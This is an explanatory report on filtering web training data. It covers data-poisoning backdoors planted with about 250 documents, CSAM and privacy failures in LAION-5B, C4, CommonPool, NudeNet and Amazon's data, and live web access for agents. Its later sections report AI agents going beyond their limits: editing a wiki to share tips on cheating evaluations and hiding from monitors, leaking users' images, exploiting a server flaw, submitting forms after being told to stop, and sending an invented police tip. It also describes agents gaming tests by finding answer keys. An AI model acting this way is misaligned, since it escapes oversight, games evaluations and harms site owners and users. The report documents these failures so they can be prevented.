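Earlier research on data poisoning usually assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%. If an attack requires a fixed percentage, it becomes harder as collections grow, because the attacker must plant more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a fixed number of documents is enough regardless of the collection's size.

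The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text, up to about 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. They also tried some other amounts of clean text and ran each setup three times, for a total of 72 models.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted to create a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish after the trigger phrase but write normally otherwise. To test for it, they had each model continue 300 prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised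 perplexity by more than 50.

The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so their share fell by a factor of more than 20 while the effect stayed about the same.

Souly and colleagues got similar results with other behaviours. They continued training a half-trained public model with 6.9 billion parameters on text that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, whether these made up 0.1% or 5% of the text. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. Complying with harmful requests is more worrying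 than producing gibberish, but the poison was in fine-tuning data, which usually doesn't come straight from a crawl.

A low percentage of missed pages therefore offers little reassurance. An attacker who needs 250 documents in the collection has to plant about 2,500 if the filter catches 90% of them at random, and 25,000 if it catches 99%. Better recall makes the attack harder, but attackers don't have to place documents at random. They can download the public blocklists, test their text against public classifiers, and put it on an expired domain or a site that everyone permits. Sampling is also very unlikely to reveal the attack. If a billion pages include 250 poisoned ones, a random sample of 3,000 has less than a one in a thousand chance of containing any.

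The figure of 250 documents has several limitations. The researchers put the documents directly into the training data, so they didn't test how many would survive filtering, and ordinary quality rules might reject a page that is largely random tokens. Gibberish is also a simple behaviour to teach, and Souly and colleagues don't know whether complicated behaviours, such as getting an agent to do something malicious in a particular situation, would need more documents. They also didn't test whether the backdoors survive the safety training that developers normally apply afterwards, and earlier studies disagree on this. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The largest model was also small by current standards. The experiments do support counting planted documents in absolute numbers, at least until somebody shows that larger models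 need more.

### When toxic text makes a model easier to correct

Filtering can also remove too much. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that including some toxic text in a model's main training data can make the final model less toxic, because developers' later corrections to its behaviour work better if it has a clear representation of what to avoid.

Li and colleagues start from the idea that a model represents a feature, such as toxicity, roughly as a direction in the space of its internal numbers. A model has more features than dimensions, so some directions have to lie close together. They measure a feature's entanglement as the largest absolute cosine similarity between its direction and any other feature's. A value of 0 means the feature is separate from all others, and 1 means it shares its direction with another. In a toy model, a rare feature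 became less entangled when the training data contained more examples of it. If toxicity is badly entangled, pushing a model away from it also disturbs unrelated abilities.

To test this on language, the team trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. Every version used the same clean text from C4, and posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a lot of abusive content, made up between 0% and 25% of the total. The team then tried several corrections. One was a prompt asking for respectful text. Another was steering, which shifts some of the model's internal numbers away from a direction associated with toxic text while it writes.

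The table gives results on Toxigen, a set of prompts about minority groups. Toxicity runs from 0 to 100, and loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text. Lower is better for both.

| Correction | Toxicity, clean data | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean data | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.12 | 29.07 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
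| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Without correction, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering, its toxicity score was less than half that of the clean model at nearly the same loss. The comparison under strong steering is less clear, because the 4chan model also became noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. On another set of prompts, the advantage under weak steering was smaller, with the 4chan model scoring 20.09 and the clean model 24.83.

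Two common kinds of further training produced different gaps between the models. Training on pairs of better and worse answers reduced the Toxigen score to 27.45 for the 4chan model and 38.86 for the clean one. Fine-tuning on example answers brought the scores much closer together, at 37.62 and 39.27. With strong steering, attempts to trick the 4chan model into harmful answers succeeded 38.5% of the time, compared with 46% for the clean model.

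This is a reasonable case against deleting every offensive page, especially since strict filters also remove good text. But the evidence comes from one small model and one forum, and it concerns toxic language, which a model can learn to recognise and avoid. It does not justify tolerating CSAM or planted documents. Hazardous knowledge is different too, since the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted tampering probably because they had never learned the subject. Open-weight models trained on 4chan raise a similar worry, because anyone who runs one can switch off the steering and get the more toxic version back.

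Li and colleagues also knew exactly how much toxic text they had added. Under steering, toxicity was lowest with about 10% toxic text and rose again with more. They advise developers to find the right amount by experiment. A developer who wants to use the effect with a web crawl would first have to measure how much toxic text the crawl already contains.

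## Harmful material found in filtered collections

Developers seldom publish measurements of what their filters missed. Most of the evidence comes from outsiders who examined public collections, so it covers few of the private collections behind commercial models. Amazon, a partial exception, scanned its own training data and reported what it found, but later withdrew nearly all of those reports.

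A longer blocklist would have made little difference in several of these cases, so it matters which step failed in each. In the best-known case, a classifier had given most of the known illegal images a very high score before anyone trained a model on them.

### Early warnings about LAION's image collections

LAION, a German nonprofit that makes open datasets, released LAION-5B in 2022. It consists of about 5.85 billion links to images found through Common Crawl, each with the text that accompanied the image on its web page. Developers trained several image generators, including Stable Diffusion, on parts of the collection.

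LAION says it developed filters for illegal content and removed what they found before releasing its datasets. It kept entries for pornography and other unpleasant but mostly legal material. It trained a classifier to score how likely each image was to be unsafe, and published the scores. In the release announcement, LAION called the collection uncurated and said users could extract a "safe" subset by dropping the entries tagged as unsafe. It warned that even this subset might contain some harmful content.

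In *Multimodal datasets* (2021), Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe had already found pornography, depictions of rape, and racist and sexist stereotypes in the smaller LAION-400M. In *Into the LAION's Den* (2023), Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues found that the rate of hateful text in captions was nearly 12% higher in the English part of LAION-5B than in LAION-400M. They also found that removing images with high unsafe scores left some hateful captions behind, because the classifier had judged only the pictures.

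LAION's leaders also knew about the risk of CSAM and discussed it in public chats as early as 2021, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*.

### The Stanford audit of LAION-5B

David Thiel, then chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, began his audit in September 2023. Someone in the field had tipped him off after a researcher noticed suspicious keywords in image descriptions, according to Fortune (2023).

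Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, had to find illegal images without looking at them. He relied mainly on hash matching, including Microsoft's perceptual tool PhotoDNA, but also used cryptographic hashes, classifiers and nearest-neighbour searches. A nearest-neighbour search starts from a known image and finds others in the collection with similar visual features, so it can detect images that are not on any list of known material. Outside organisations then verified many of the new candidates. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), a charity that keeps its own database of abuse images, did much of the checking.

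The audit found 3,226 suspected instances of CSAM, and outside checks confirmed 1,008 of them. The other 2,218 are unconfirmed but may still be harmful. Thiel examined a little over 32 million entries, about half a percent of the collection. The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) reports that the researchers considered the confirmed count a significant undercount. They also couldn't check images that hosts had already taken down.

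The images came from many places, including mainstream social media and popular adult video sites, according to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. An adult blocklist could have kept out the video sites but not the social networks, and few developers would exclude a whole social network to avoid a few hundred images.

Thiel was cautious about how the images affected the models. An image generator can combine what it has learned about children with what it has learned about sex, so it could produce sexual images of children without any CSAM in its training data. He thought the illegal images probably still had some influence, and he worried particularly about repeated copies, which could reinforce the likeness of specific victims.

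LAION took down LAION-5B and LAION-400M on 19 December 2023. It told reporters that it had a "zero tolerance policy" for illegal content, and later complained that it had learned of the audit from Bloomberg one day before publication. It argues that Stanford had known for weeks or months, and that earlier notice would have let LAION remove the links sooner. This is a fair point about how to report a safety problem, but Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) notes that developers had been flagging at least some of the images in online forums since April.

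Taking down the official copy left all the others in place. Many people had already downloaded the links, some had downloaded the images, and developers had released models trained on them. The Stanford report recommended withdrawing image generators trained on LAION-5B where feasible. The following year, Runway, an AI company that had worked with Stable Diffusion's developer, removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024).

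### What LAION removed to make Re-LAION-5B

LAION published Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version of LAION-5B, in August 2024. It could clean the dataset without opening any links because it already had a cryptographic hash for every image. It had computed the hashes in early 2023 to guard against the expired-domain attack that Carlini and colleagues described.

LAION (2024) compared its hashes with lists from three sources:

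| Source of the hashes | Hashes supplied | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| Internet Watch Foundation | 2.2 million | 18 |
| C3P | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |

The matches add up to 2,861, but LAION removed only 2,236 links, presumably because the lists overlap. The removed links included the 1,008 that outside checks had confirmed for Thiel.

Judging by these figures, a developer who checks against one list may find very little. LAION already had a partnership with the Internet Watch Foundation before the audit, but the foundation's hashes would have caught fewer than 1% of the links that LAION eventually removed. C3P's much longer list would have caught about half. The foundation also supplied hashes of known illegal addresses, but these matched only one link, so even a specialist address list was almost no help with a collection of direct links to image files.

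Thiel's short list did best because he had made it by searching this very collection. Nobody could have had it before the audit.

LAION calls 2,236 a strict upper bound on links to CSAM known to its partners, and argues that this figure refutes claims of many thousands. Some of the links were certainly dead by 2024, so fewer probably still led to an illegal image. But the total amount of CSAM in LAION-5B could have been higher than 2,236, because matching by cryptographic hash would have missed resized or recompressed copies and any image that wasn't on the lists.

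C3P's list and Thiel's shared a little over 600 matches. Applying the two-filter formula to that overlap gives a rough estimate of just over 3,000 matching links in total, some 800 or 900 more than LAION removed. The estimate is shaky because Thiel's hashes included suspected images that nobody had confirmed, and because C3P had helped with his audit, so the lists were not independent. Still, it suggests that LAION had no good reason to treat its count as complete.

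LAION also checked the classifier scores it had published in 2022 and found that the overwhelming majority of the matched images scored above 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. This may be partly because Thiel had used classifiers in his own search. Even so, the classifier had evidently flagged most of the known material, and LAION had left it to users to act on the scores.

Re-LAION-5B comes in two versions. For the first, LAION removed entries that scored above 0.95 and whose text also contained suspicious keywords recommended by child-protection organisations. Filtering by score alone would have been less precise. The combined filter removed about 65 million entries, or 1.1% of the collection, roughly 29,000 for each known illegal link. For the second version, LAION lowered the threshold to 0.45 to exclude most pornography, and removed 176 million entries. About 5.5 billion remain, so the loss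 hardly matters for training.

The threshold of 0.95 isn't entirely safe either. LAION states that no matched image scored lower, but in its log of the work it also mentions 92 samples from Thiel that did. LAION removed the known ones by hash, but an unknown image with a similar score would have stayed in the first version.

The hashes also couldn't identify pictures that were legal but private. Human Rights Watch sent LAION 399 links to images that might reveal personal details of children. LAION could confirm only some of these, but removed all the matching links as a precaution.

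People who still hold the old collection can compare it with the new one and delete the entries that are no longer included. LAION considers this safe because the two collections differ by millions of entries, nearly all harmless, so the comparison doesn't give anyone a usable list of illegal links. But this method only works if people know about the problem and choose to fix it. LAION now recommends getting hash lists from expert organisations before building a collection from the web.

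### What C4's word list missed and what it deleted

C4 had a much cruder safeguard. Its developers at Google relied on the strict word-list rule described earlier and used no blocklist of addresses.

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues rebuilt the English collection with and without the word list. The list had reduced the collection from about 395 million documents to 365 million. The researchers used software to sort 100,000 of the deleted documents into 50 groups with similar vocabulary. Sixteen groups, containing 31% of the documents, were mostly sexual. The rest covered subjects such as medicine, science, law and politics. Grouping by vocabulary is imprecise, and the list was also meant to catch slurs, but a large part of what it deleted seems to have been ordinary text.

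The list removed some kinds of documents much more often than others. The researchers used another program to estimate each document's dialect from its words, and found that the list had removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. The list was also especially likely to remove documents that mentioned sexual orientation. The researchers read a small sample of deleted documents containing the words "gay" or "lesbian". Most were sexual or offensive, but 36% of those with "gay" and 22% of those with "lesbian" were neither.

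Two years later, the *Washington Post* article *Inside the secret list of websites that make AI like ChatGPT sound smart* (Schaul, Chen and Tiku, 2023) examined what remained in C4 after filtering. The *Post* worked with the Allen Institute for AI to rank the dataset's roughly 15 million sites by how much text each had contributed, and sorted them by subject using data from a web analytics company. About a third had no category, mostly because they were no longer online, which shows how quickly a list of web addresses goes out of date.

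The collection still included the white supremacist forum Stormfront, 4chan, and Kiwi Farms, a site known for organised harassment. The *Post* also found hundreds of pornographic sites and more than 72,000 instances of "swastika". The word was on the list of banned terms, so the software apparently didn't apply the list reliably.

An address filter could remove all of Stormfront with a single blocklist entry. UT1's hate category is small, so a developer should check that it includes the forum. One entry each would also remove two sites, ranked 40th and 73rd, that republish voter registration records from Colorado and Florida. These records are public, but a developer may not want a model to memorise the names and home addresses in them.

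A URL filter would have been less useful for keeping out test answers. Dodge and colleagues searched C4 for the answers that models are supposed to produce on several standard language tests, and found between about 2% and 25% of them, depending on the test. These answers were on ordinary pages that no safety list would include.

C4's developers could have found both kinds of error themselves, with little computing. They would have found the lost medical and legal pages by reading a sample of the deletions, and Stormfront by ranking the remaining sites.

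### Faces and identity documents in CommonPool

DataComp CommonPool is a collection of 12.8 billion links to images with captions, released in 2023 and also drawn from Common Crawl. Its makers, who had LAION's experience to learn from, removed images and captions that classifiers marked as sexual or toxic. To protect privacy, they also ran a face detector over the images, and the download tool blurs the detected faces unless the user turns blurring off.

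*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) examined about 0.1% of the collection. In a small sample of images, it found more than 800 faces that the detector had missed. It estimated that the detector had missed about 102 million faces in the full collection, or roughly one for every 125 images, leaving many people identifiable.

The researchers also found credit cards, passports, driving licences and birth certificates. They confirmed more than 800 job application documents, such as CVs and cover letters, by matching them with real people online. Some disclosed a disability, the result of a background check or details of the applicant's children.

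The collection's makers addressed privacy only by blurring faces, so no step looked for passport numbers or home addresses in images. Better blurring wouldn't solve this. A category filter couldn't have helped much either, because people upload CVs to ordinary websites, and no category covers pages where someone has carelessly posted personal information.

Material is hard to remove once a collection like this is in circulation. People can ask for their own data to be deleted, but only if they know it is there. Someone who put a CV online in 2015 has little reason to look for it in an image collection.

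### NudeNet, a collection for building nudity filters

NudeNet is a collection of more than 700,000 images from social media, image hosts and pornographic sites. Researchers use it to train software that detects nudity, the kind of software other developers rely on to filter content.

The Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) compared the dataset's images with its own database and reviewed the results by hand. It found nearly 680 that it knows or suspects are sexual abuse material or other harmful images of minors, according to its *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*, published in October 2025. More than 120 show identified or known victims. C3P didn't search for abuse images that were new to it, so the true number may be higher.

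By this count, about one image in 1,000 was abusive or suspected to be. LAION's 2,236 links come to about one in 2.6 million. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because C3P counted a wider range of material and reviewed matches by hand, while LAION counted only exact matches. But a difference of this size is plausible, since collecting nude images from sites where strangers upload them will bring in abuse images at a far higher rate than a general crawl does.

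C3P doesn't describe any filter that the makers of NudeNet applied. An adult blocklist would have excluded the material they wanted. The missing step was a hash check before release, and C3P's director of technology considers the presence of known images in such datasets largely preventable.

The collection had been available on Academic Torrents, a site for sharing research data, since June 2019. C3P sent a removal notice, and the images are no longer available there. In the six years it was available, more than 250 academic works cited or used the collection or a classifier trained on it. C3P looked at 50 of them and found that 13 had used the images and 29 the classifier. The researchers who used the images may have had illegal ones on their computers without knowing it. Those who used the classifier probably didn't, but their software had been trained on such images.

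C3P wants university ethics boards to ask where a project's training data comes from. It seems sensible for filter builders to ask this too. A developer who downloads a nudity classifier should find out which images its makers trained it on and whether anyone checked them.

### Amazon's million reports

At Amazon, a filter removed the suspected images before training. Most of the trouble came from what the company did with the results.

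Amazon collects public web data to train its models and scans it for CSAM by hash matching. US law requires online services to report suspected CSAM to NCMEC, the national clearinghouse for such reports. Amazon AI Services, the account Amazon uses for this scanning, filed 30,759 reports in 2024 and about 1.1 million in 2025.

Outsiders at first misunderstood these reports. NCMEC's form had a single "Generative AI" checkbox, which a company might tick for a generated image, a user's prompt or a photograph found in training data. In July 2025, the *New York Times* reported a surge of AI-generated abuse images, citing 485,000 AI-related reports in six months. Amazon had filed 380,000 of these and said none involved an AI-generated image. Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn describes in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* how the misunderstanding spread to the public and a Senate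 press release. It lasted until Bloomberg investigated in January 2026.

NCMEC's main complaint was that it couldn't act on the reports. *Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by The Star, quotes the head of NCMEC's tipline as saying that Amazon gave almost no information about where the images came from or whether they were still online. Without a web address, NCMEC can't ask a site to remove a picture, and the police can't look for the person who posted it. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that the reports also didn't include the file or its hash.

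Amazon replied that it had obtained the data from outside sources and didn't have the details. It also said that it had warned NCMEC about this when it set up the reporting channel in 2024, according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*. But the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* records that NCMEC told the US Senate that a representative of Amazon AI Services had said the company designed its systems not to collect or keep information about the content.

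Amazon also told Bloomberg that it had deliberately set a loose threshold, which produced many false positives. In an April letter to the committee's chairman, Amazon (2026) said human review had found that 4,376 of the 1,098,047 reported images and videos were CSAM and the other 99.6% were not. Amazon withdrew the false reports and gave NCMEC the missing source addresses for the confirmed images where it could find them.

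A precision of 0.4%, or one correct flag in about 250, is surprisingly low for hash matching. Amazon presumably used perceptual hashes and counted even distant hashes as matches. This was reasonable for cleaning training data, because Amazon had scanned billions of items and losing a million harmless ones would make no noticeable difference to a model. But it was a poor choice for reports to NCMEC, which people have to act on. Amazon could have used the loose threshold to decide what to delete and had someone review the matches before reporting them.

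The 99.6% is Amazon's own figure. The review covered only what the scan had flagged, and the scan looked only for known images. Amazon therefore has a good estimate of how often the flags were correct, but no estimate of what share of the harmful material the scan found.

Other developers found such material too. Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg they had reported suspected CSAM from training data. Meta and Anthropic said they also scan for it, and Anthropic had found nothing to report. An NCMEC official told Bloomberg that the other companies had together made just "a handful of reports", but NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) counts more than 12,000 reports in 2025 of CSAM in training data, excluding Amazon's. That is nearly three times Amazon's confirmed total, though NCMEC doesn't break the figure down by company or say how many of the reports it confirmed.

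By August 2026, people were confirming Amazon's matches from the public web before the company reported them, and its reports included the files and their source addresses, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*. Amazon kept the images out of its models, but only after downloading them.

### The failed steps side by side

| Collection | Filter in use | Finding | Failed step | Remedy |
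|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-5B | Filters for illegal content; unsafe scores published with the links | 3,226 suspected CSAM images, 1,008 confirmed; LAION later removed 2,236 links | No check against hash lists before release; high-scoring entries stayed in | Withdrawal; hash matching and score thresholds for Re-LAION-5B |
| C4 | List of obscene words | Stormfront and pornographic sites remained; 42% of documents in African American English deleted | Word list used without an address list or a review of deletions | Block known hate sites; read samples of both deleted and kept pages |
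| CommonPool | Classifiers for sexual and toxic content; automatic face blurring | An estimated 102 million unblurred faces; passports, credit cards and CVs | Face detector missed faces; no step looked for documents | Search images for documents and personal details before release |
| NudeNet | None described | Nearly 680 known or suspected abuse images or other harmful images of minors | No hash check before release | Removal from Academic Torrents; hash checks and ethics review |
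| Amazon's training data | Hash matching with a loose threshold | 1,098,047 flagged files, of which 4,376 were confirmed as CSAM | No human review before reporting; source addresses missing from reports | Human review; source addresses and files included in reports |

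## Live web access during training and evaluation

LAION-5B and C4 were fixed collections, so auditors could search them years after their release. A model with live web access reads pages that may change later, and its tools can also send text and files to the sites it visits. A URL filter can block some bad pages, but it does much less to limit what the tools send.

Developers have given models live web access during both training and evaluation. An evaluation measures what a model can do without changing its weights. If the model makes an unwanted edit to a website, the damage to the site is the same in either case, but only training can teach the model to make more such edits.

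### Why developers gave models live access

Live web access can help a model answer questions that need more recent information than its training crawl contains. OpenAI also considers an internet connection useful for teaching browsing and other web skills, according to IANS's *Rogue AI threat*, although it has since moved the training of its most advanced models to saved pages.

Developers also used the live web because an existing search engine saved them from building their own. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes an early browsing model from OpenAI. The team trained versions of GPT-3 to answer questions from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The model searched with Microsoft's Bing, which already had a large and current index, so the team could concentrate on teaching the model to use it.

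WebGPT browsed the web through a text interface. At each step it received a summary containing the question, part of the current page and a record of its earlier actions. It had to reply with one of a few commands, which let it search Bing, follow a numbered link, find a phrase, scroll, go back, save a quotation or stop. The software ignored anything else the model wrote. Once it stopped browsing, it composed an answer from the quotations it had saved.

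People first used the same browser to answer questions, taking about 15 minutes each time. The team trained the model to imitate about 6,000 of these sessions. It then collected about 21,500 comparisons between two answers and used most of them to train a reward model to predict which answer people would prefer.

The researchers tried using the reward model for reinforcement learning and, separately, to pick the highest-scoring of 64 answers the imitating model gave to each question. People preferred the reinforcement-learning model's answers to the plain imitator's 58% of the time, and the best-of-64 answers 68% of the time. Best-of-64 may have done better because a model with many attempts can visit many more websites and judge afterwards what was useful. With up to 100 actions per attempt, a single question could lead to 6,400 actions, too many for anyone to approve each one by hand.

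### The two sites WebGPT blocked

WebGPT's software removed every search result and link that led to reddit.com or quora.com, the only two sites on its address filter. The team blocked them to stop the model from copying answers that people had already posted there, not because the sites were harmful. Copying was a particular risk with Reddit because most of the questions came from it.

A content filter also replaced a page with an error message if the page shared ten consecutive words with the question or, where the team had one, a reference answer. This filter could stop an exact copy on a site that the address filter did not block. The address filter could stop a reworded answer on Reddit, but a reworded answer on an unblocked site would have passed both filters.

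WebGPT had no blocklist of its own for unreliable pages. It relied on Bing's filtering and on instructions for people to prefer trustworthy sources, but it still sometimes quoted very poor ones. For example, when asked about dreams and wishes, it answered that a wish can come true "by the power of thought."

Nakano and colleagues also considered how the model might affect other people's sites, for example by editing Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its own answer. The model would not need a human demonstration to learn this. If it made such an edit by chance, reinforcement learning would probably make the behaviour more common, because the reward model gives higher scores to answers with convincing support.

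The WebGPT paper judged the risk from its model's web access to be very low. The model could only send queries to Bing and follow existing links, and it had no command for filling in a form. The paper accepted that a capable enough system might find a way to do more, but considered WebGPT far from that point. For more capable models, the paper said developers should meet a higher burden of proof before allowing web access, even in training. It also suggested tripwire tests, which are traps that alert the developer when a model tries something it shouldn't.

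This argument depended on the short list of commands and the weakness of the model, not on the two blocked sites. A blocklist of four million adult domains wouldn't have changed it, because Wikipedia would still have been available. Developers have since given agents full browsers and code environments, and models are far more capable, so neither reason holds today.

### An address filter, request by request

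The search tool drops results from blocked hosts, and the proxy checks each address before it contacts a site. If the site redirects the request, the proxy has to check the new address too. When the proxy blocks a page, the model gets an error and usually tries another source, because the task still rewards a correct answer.

The next table follows six invented requests through a filter that blocks adult and phishing sites.

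| Request | Category of the site | Decision | Effect outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for advice on burns | Search engine | Allowed | The search company receives the query |
| Open a page on a listed phishing site | Phishing | Refused | None |
| Open the nurse's post | Health | Allowed | One more page view |
| Submit a comment under her post | Health | Allowed | Her readers see the comment |
| Open a wiki article on first aid | Reference | Allowed | One more page view |
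| Save a change to that article | Reference | Allowed | The article changes for every reader |

The filter allows the comment and the edit because it allows the blog and the wiki they appear on. More accurate categories would make no difference, since "health" and "reference" are already correct.

A proxy that can recognise form submissions should refuse them by default. But website operators decide what their servers do with a request, so the type of request alone doesn't guarantee that it only reads data.

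### Test answers on the live web

WebGPT's developers blocked two sites to keep the model from copying answers. An agent with web access can also copy answers when it is being evaluated.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, studied leaks of test material to agents that carry out long searches and combine what they find. They distinguish three types of leak, from mildest to worst: a page with information about the test, a page with the context of a question, and a page with the answer. They wrote programs to detect each type and ran current agents on six public tests. Leaks were widespread and raised scores by up to 4%.

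That is a modest amount, but developers often use such tests to compare models whose scores are only a few points apart. The effect may also grow as a test ages and people post more solutions.

Blocking the site where a test is published removes the most obvious source, but copies on other sites remain available. Blocking can also keep agents from software and documentation they need, because many tests are on large hosting sites that provide both. Wang and colleagues recommend running agents in isolated environments, publishing the record of their searches and controlling access to the tests.

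A developer can also leave the sites open and check afterwards what the agent retrieved. *Agent2World* (2025) describes a system that writes small simulated worlds as formal code, with help from an agent that searches the web. To see whether this agent had found the solutions online, the researchers searched all the text it had retrieved for any run of ten tokens that also appeared in the correct code. They found none in 32 tasks from one test or 18 from another.

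This is good evidence against wholesale copying, though 50 clean tasks are still compatible with leaks in up to about 6% of similar tasks. An exact comparison would also miss a copied solution with renamed variables. But the comparison takes very little computing, and any developer who keeps the retrieved text can do it.

A leak does more lasting harm in training than in a test. If an agent earns the same reward for finding an answer key as for solving the problem, training favours whichever is easier. Agents can also learn to evade restrictions this way. Anthropic is removing or repairing training environments that reward models for working around the limits of their tools, according to ANI's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*.

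### OpenAI's agents and the German wiki

In 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating used other people's websites to exchange advice on cheating. The best-known of these sites is DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language programming wiki that anyone can edit. The agents were doing timed retrieval tasks in an environment that OpenAI had intended only for reading the internet. In May they found that they could write to the wiki, according to eSecurity Planet.

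OpenAI's AI agents made more than 15,000 edits to a German wiki in about two months, according to Nolan (2026), *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*. They posted tips on cheating in the evaluation, hacking, and hiding their behaviour from the people monitoring them. When the wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, the agents kept posting.

These details come mainly from the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers. About half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. The collective also found that the edits stopped abruptly after visits from people or organisations linked to OpenAI, and inferred that staff had noticed the agents and shut them down. Satter reported for Reuters that OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks before the company confirmed it on 5 September.

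OpenAI called it a case of misalignment, meaning that an AI system didn't follow human intentions, and argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such cases. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report, but not when. The EU's AI Act gives developers of models that pose a systemic risk 15 days to report a serious incident, or two days for the most severe kind.

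Adding DseWiki to a blocklist would have protected that wiki but probably little else, and a developer can't list every editable page on the web. Six sets of investigators later found more than ten other sites where the agents had communicated during a test that restricted posting, according to PYMNTS's *Independent Investigators Uncover Broader Rogue Activity by OpenAI Agents*. The sites included text-storage sites and wikis up to two decades old. The findings showed agents evading restrictions but not hacking.

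In the incident, agents edited a wiki to do better on a task, much as Nakano and colleagues had imagined five years earlier. Their prediction that reinforcement learning would encourage this is harder to assess, because the edits happened during evaluation and the public accounts don't show whether earlier training had rewarded anything similar.

### US government data and users' images

On 25 September, OpenAI published more results from a review of what its models had done online during training and evaluation. The company expects the review to take several months.

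OpenAI's models used public information from the Census Bureau and two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. An OpenAI spokesperson quoted in CNA's *OpenAI's models accessed US government websites* said the review mostly found "routine research tasks", and that models often use government sites as authoritative sources. OpenAI found no sign that the models had used SEC credentials, seen non-public information or changed any SEC data, according to Huamani and Burke (2026), in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*.

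A developer would normally want a research agent to look up population figures on the Census Bureau's website, and no sensible filter would prevent it. But OpenAI's agents also reposted SEC data elsewhere, according to Constantin's *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* (2026). OpenAI notified dozens of organisations, including governments and universities, whose sites its models may have affected. In some cases the models may have bypassed security controls or made a site less available to others, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Confirms Its AI Models Accessed US Government Websites* (2026).

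Agents also sent training and evaluation data to outside services. Most of it didn't come from users, but OpenAI found 53 cases in which agents had put users' images on image-hosting sites at unlisted links. The company had stored these images in anonymised form for training, and it says it therefore can't identify or notify the people who supplied them (PetaPixel, *OpenAI Says Agents Leaked 53 Private Images From ChatGPT Users*, 2026). The hosting companies removed most of the images at OpenAI's request.

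An ordinary category filter might have prevented some of these uploads. A few of UT1's categories, such as file hosting, chat and webmail, describe what people do on a site. Blocking them limits a research agent only slightly. But the list would miss smaller image hosts and the many other sites that accept uploads.

Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had attempted a rudimentary hack on a US Department of Education website. The attempt failed, and the department found no evidence of impact. Transluce also reported unintended use of other federal and state websites, but couldn't clearly attribute all of it to OpenAI.

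In June, a model that OpenAI was testing gained unauthorised access to an Australian government website for reporting healthcare data, according to ETV Bharat. The Australian prime minister said the breach didn't appear to have compromised citizens' personal information.

### Anthropic's report of 9 October

Anthropic searched its own records and published its findings on 9 October 2026. Most of the cases come from evaluations, and the table lists the main cases.

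| Model | Setting | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Evaluation | Exploited a flaw on a university's server to run commands there and complete a calculation |
| An unreleased research model | Evaluation with a practice copy of a form | Submitted the real government form |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Evaluation | Submitted a form several times after an instruction to stop before the last step |
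| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Example tasks on randomly chosen web pages | Sent an invented tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police |
| Claude Mythos 5 | One evaluation and one internal research task | Obtained public records for which the agencies charge a fee |

Claude submitted the forms for different reasons, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. In the evaluation where Haiku 4.5 was supposed to stop before the last step, it expected another confirmation page and didn't get one. Either the practice form failed to load or the model accidentally closed it. For the police tip, the instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but didn't mention submitting forms. Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content and wasn't trying to deceive anyone, though the company may revise this view.

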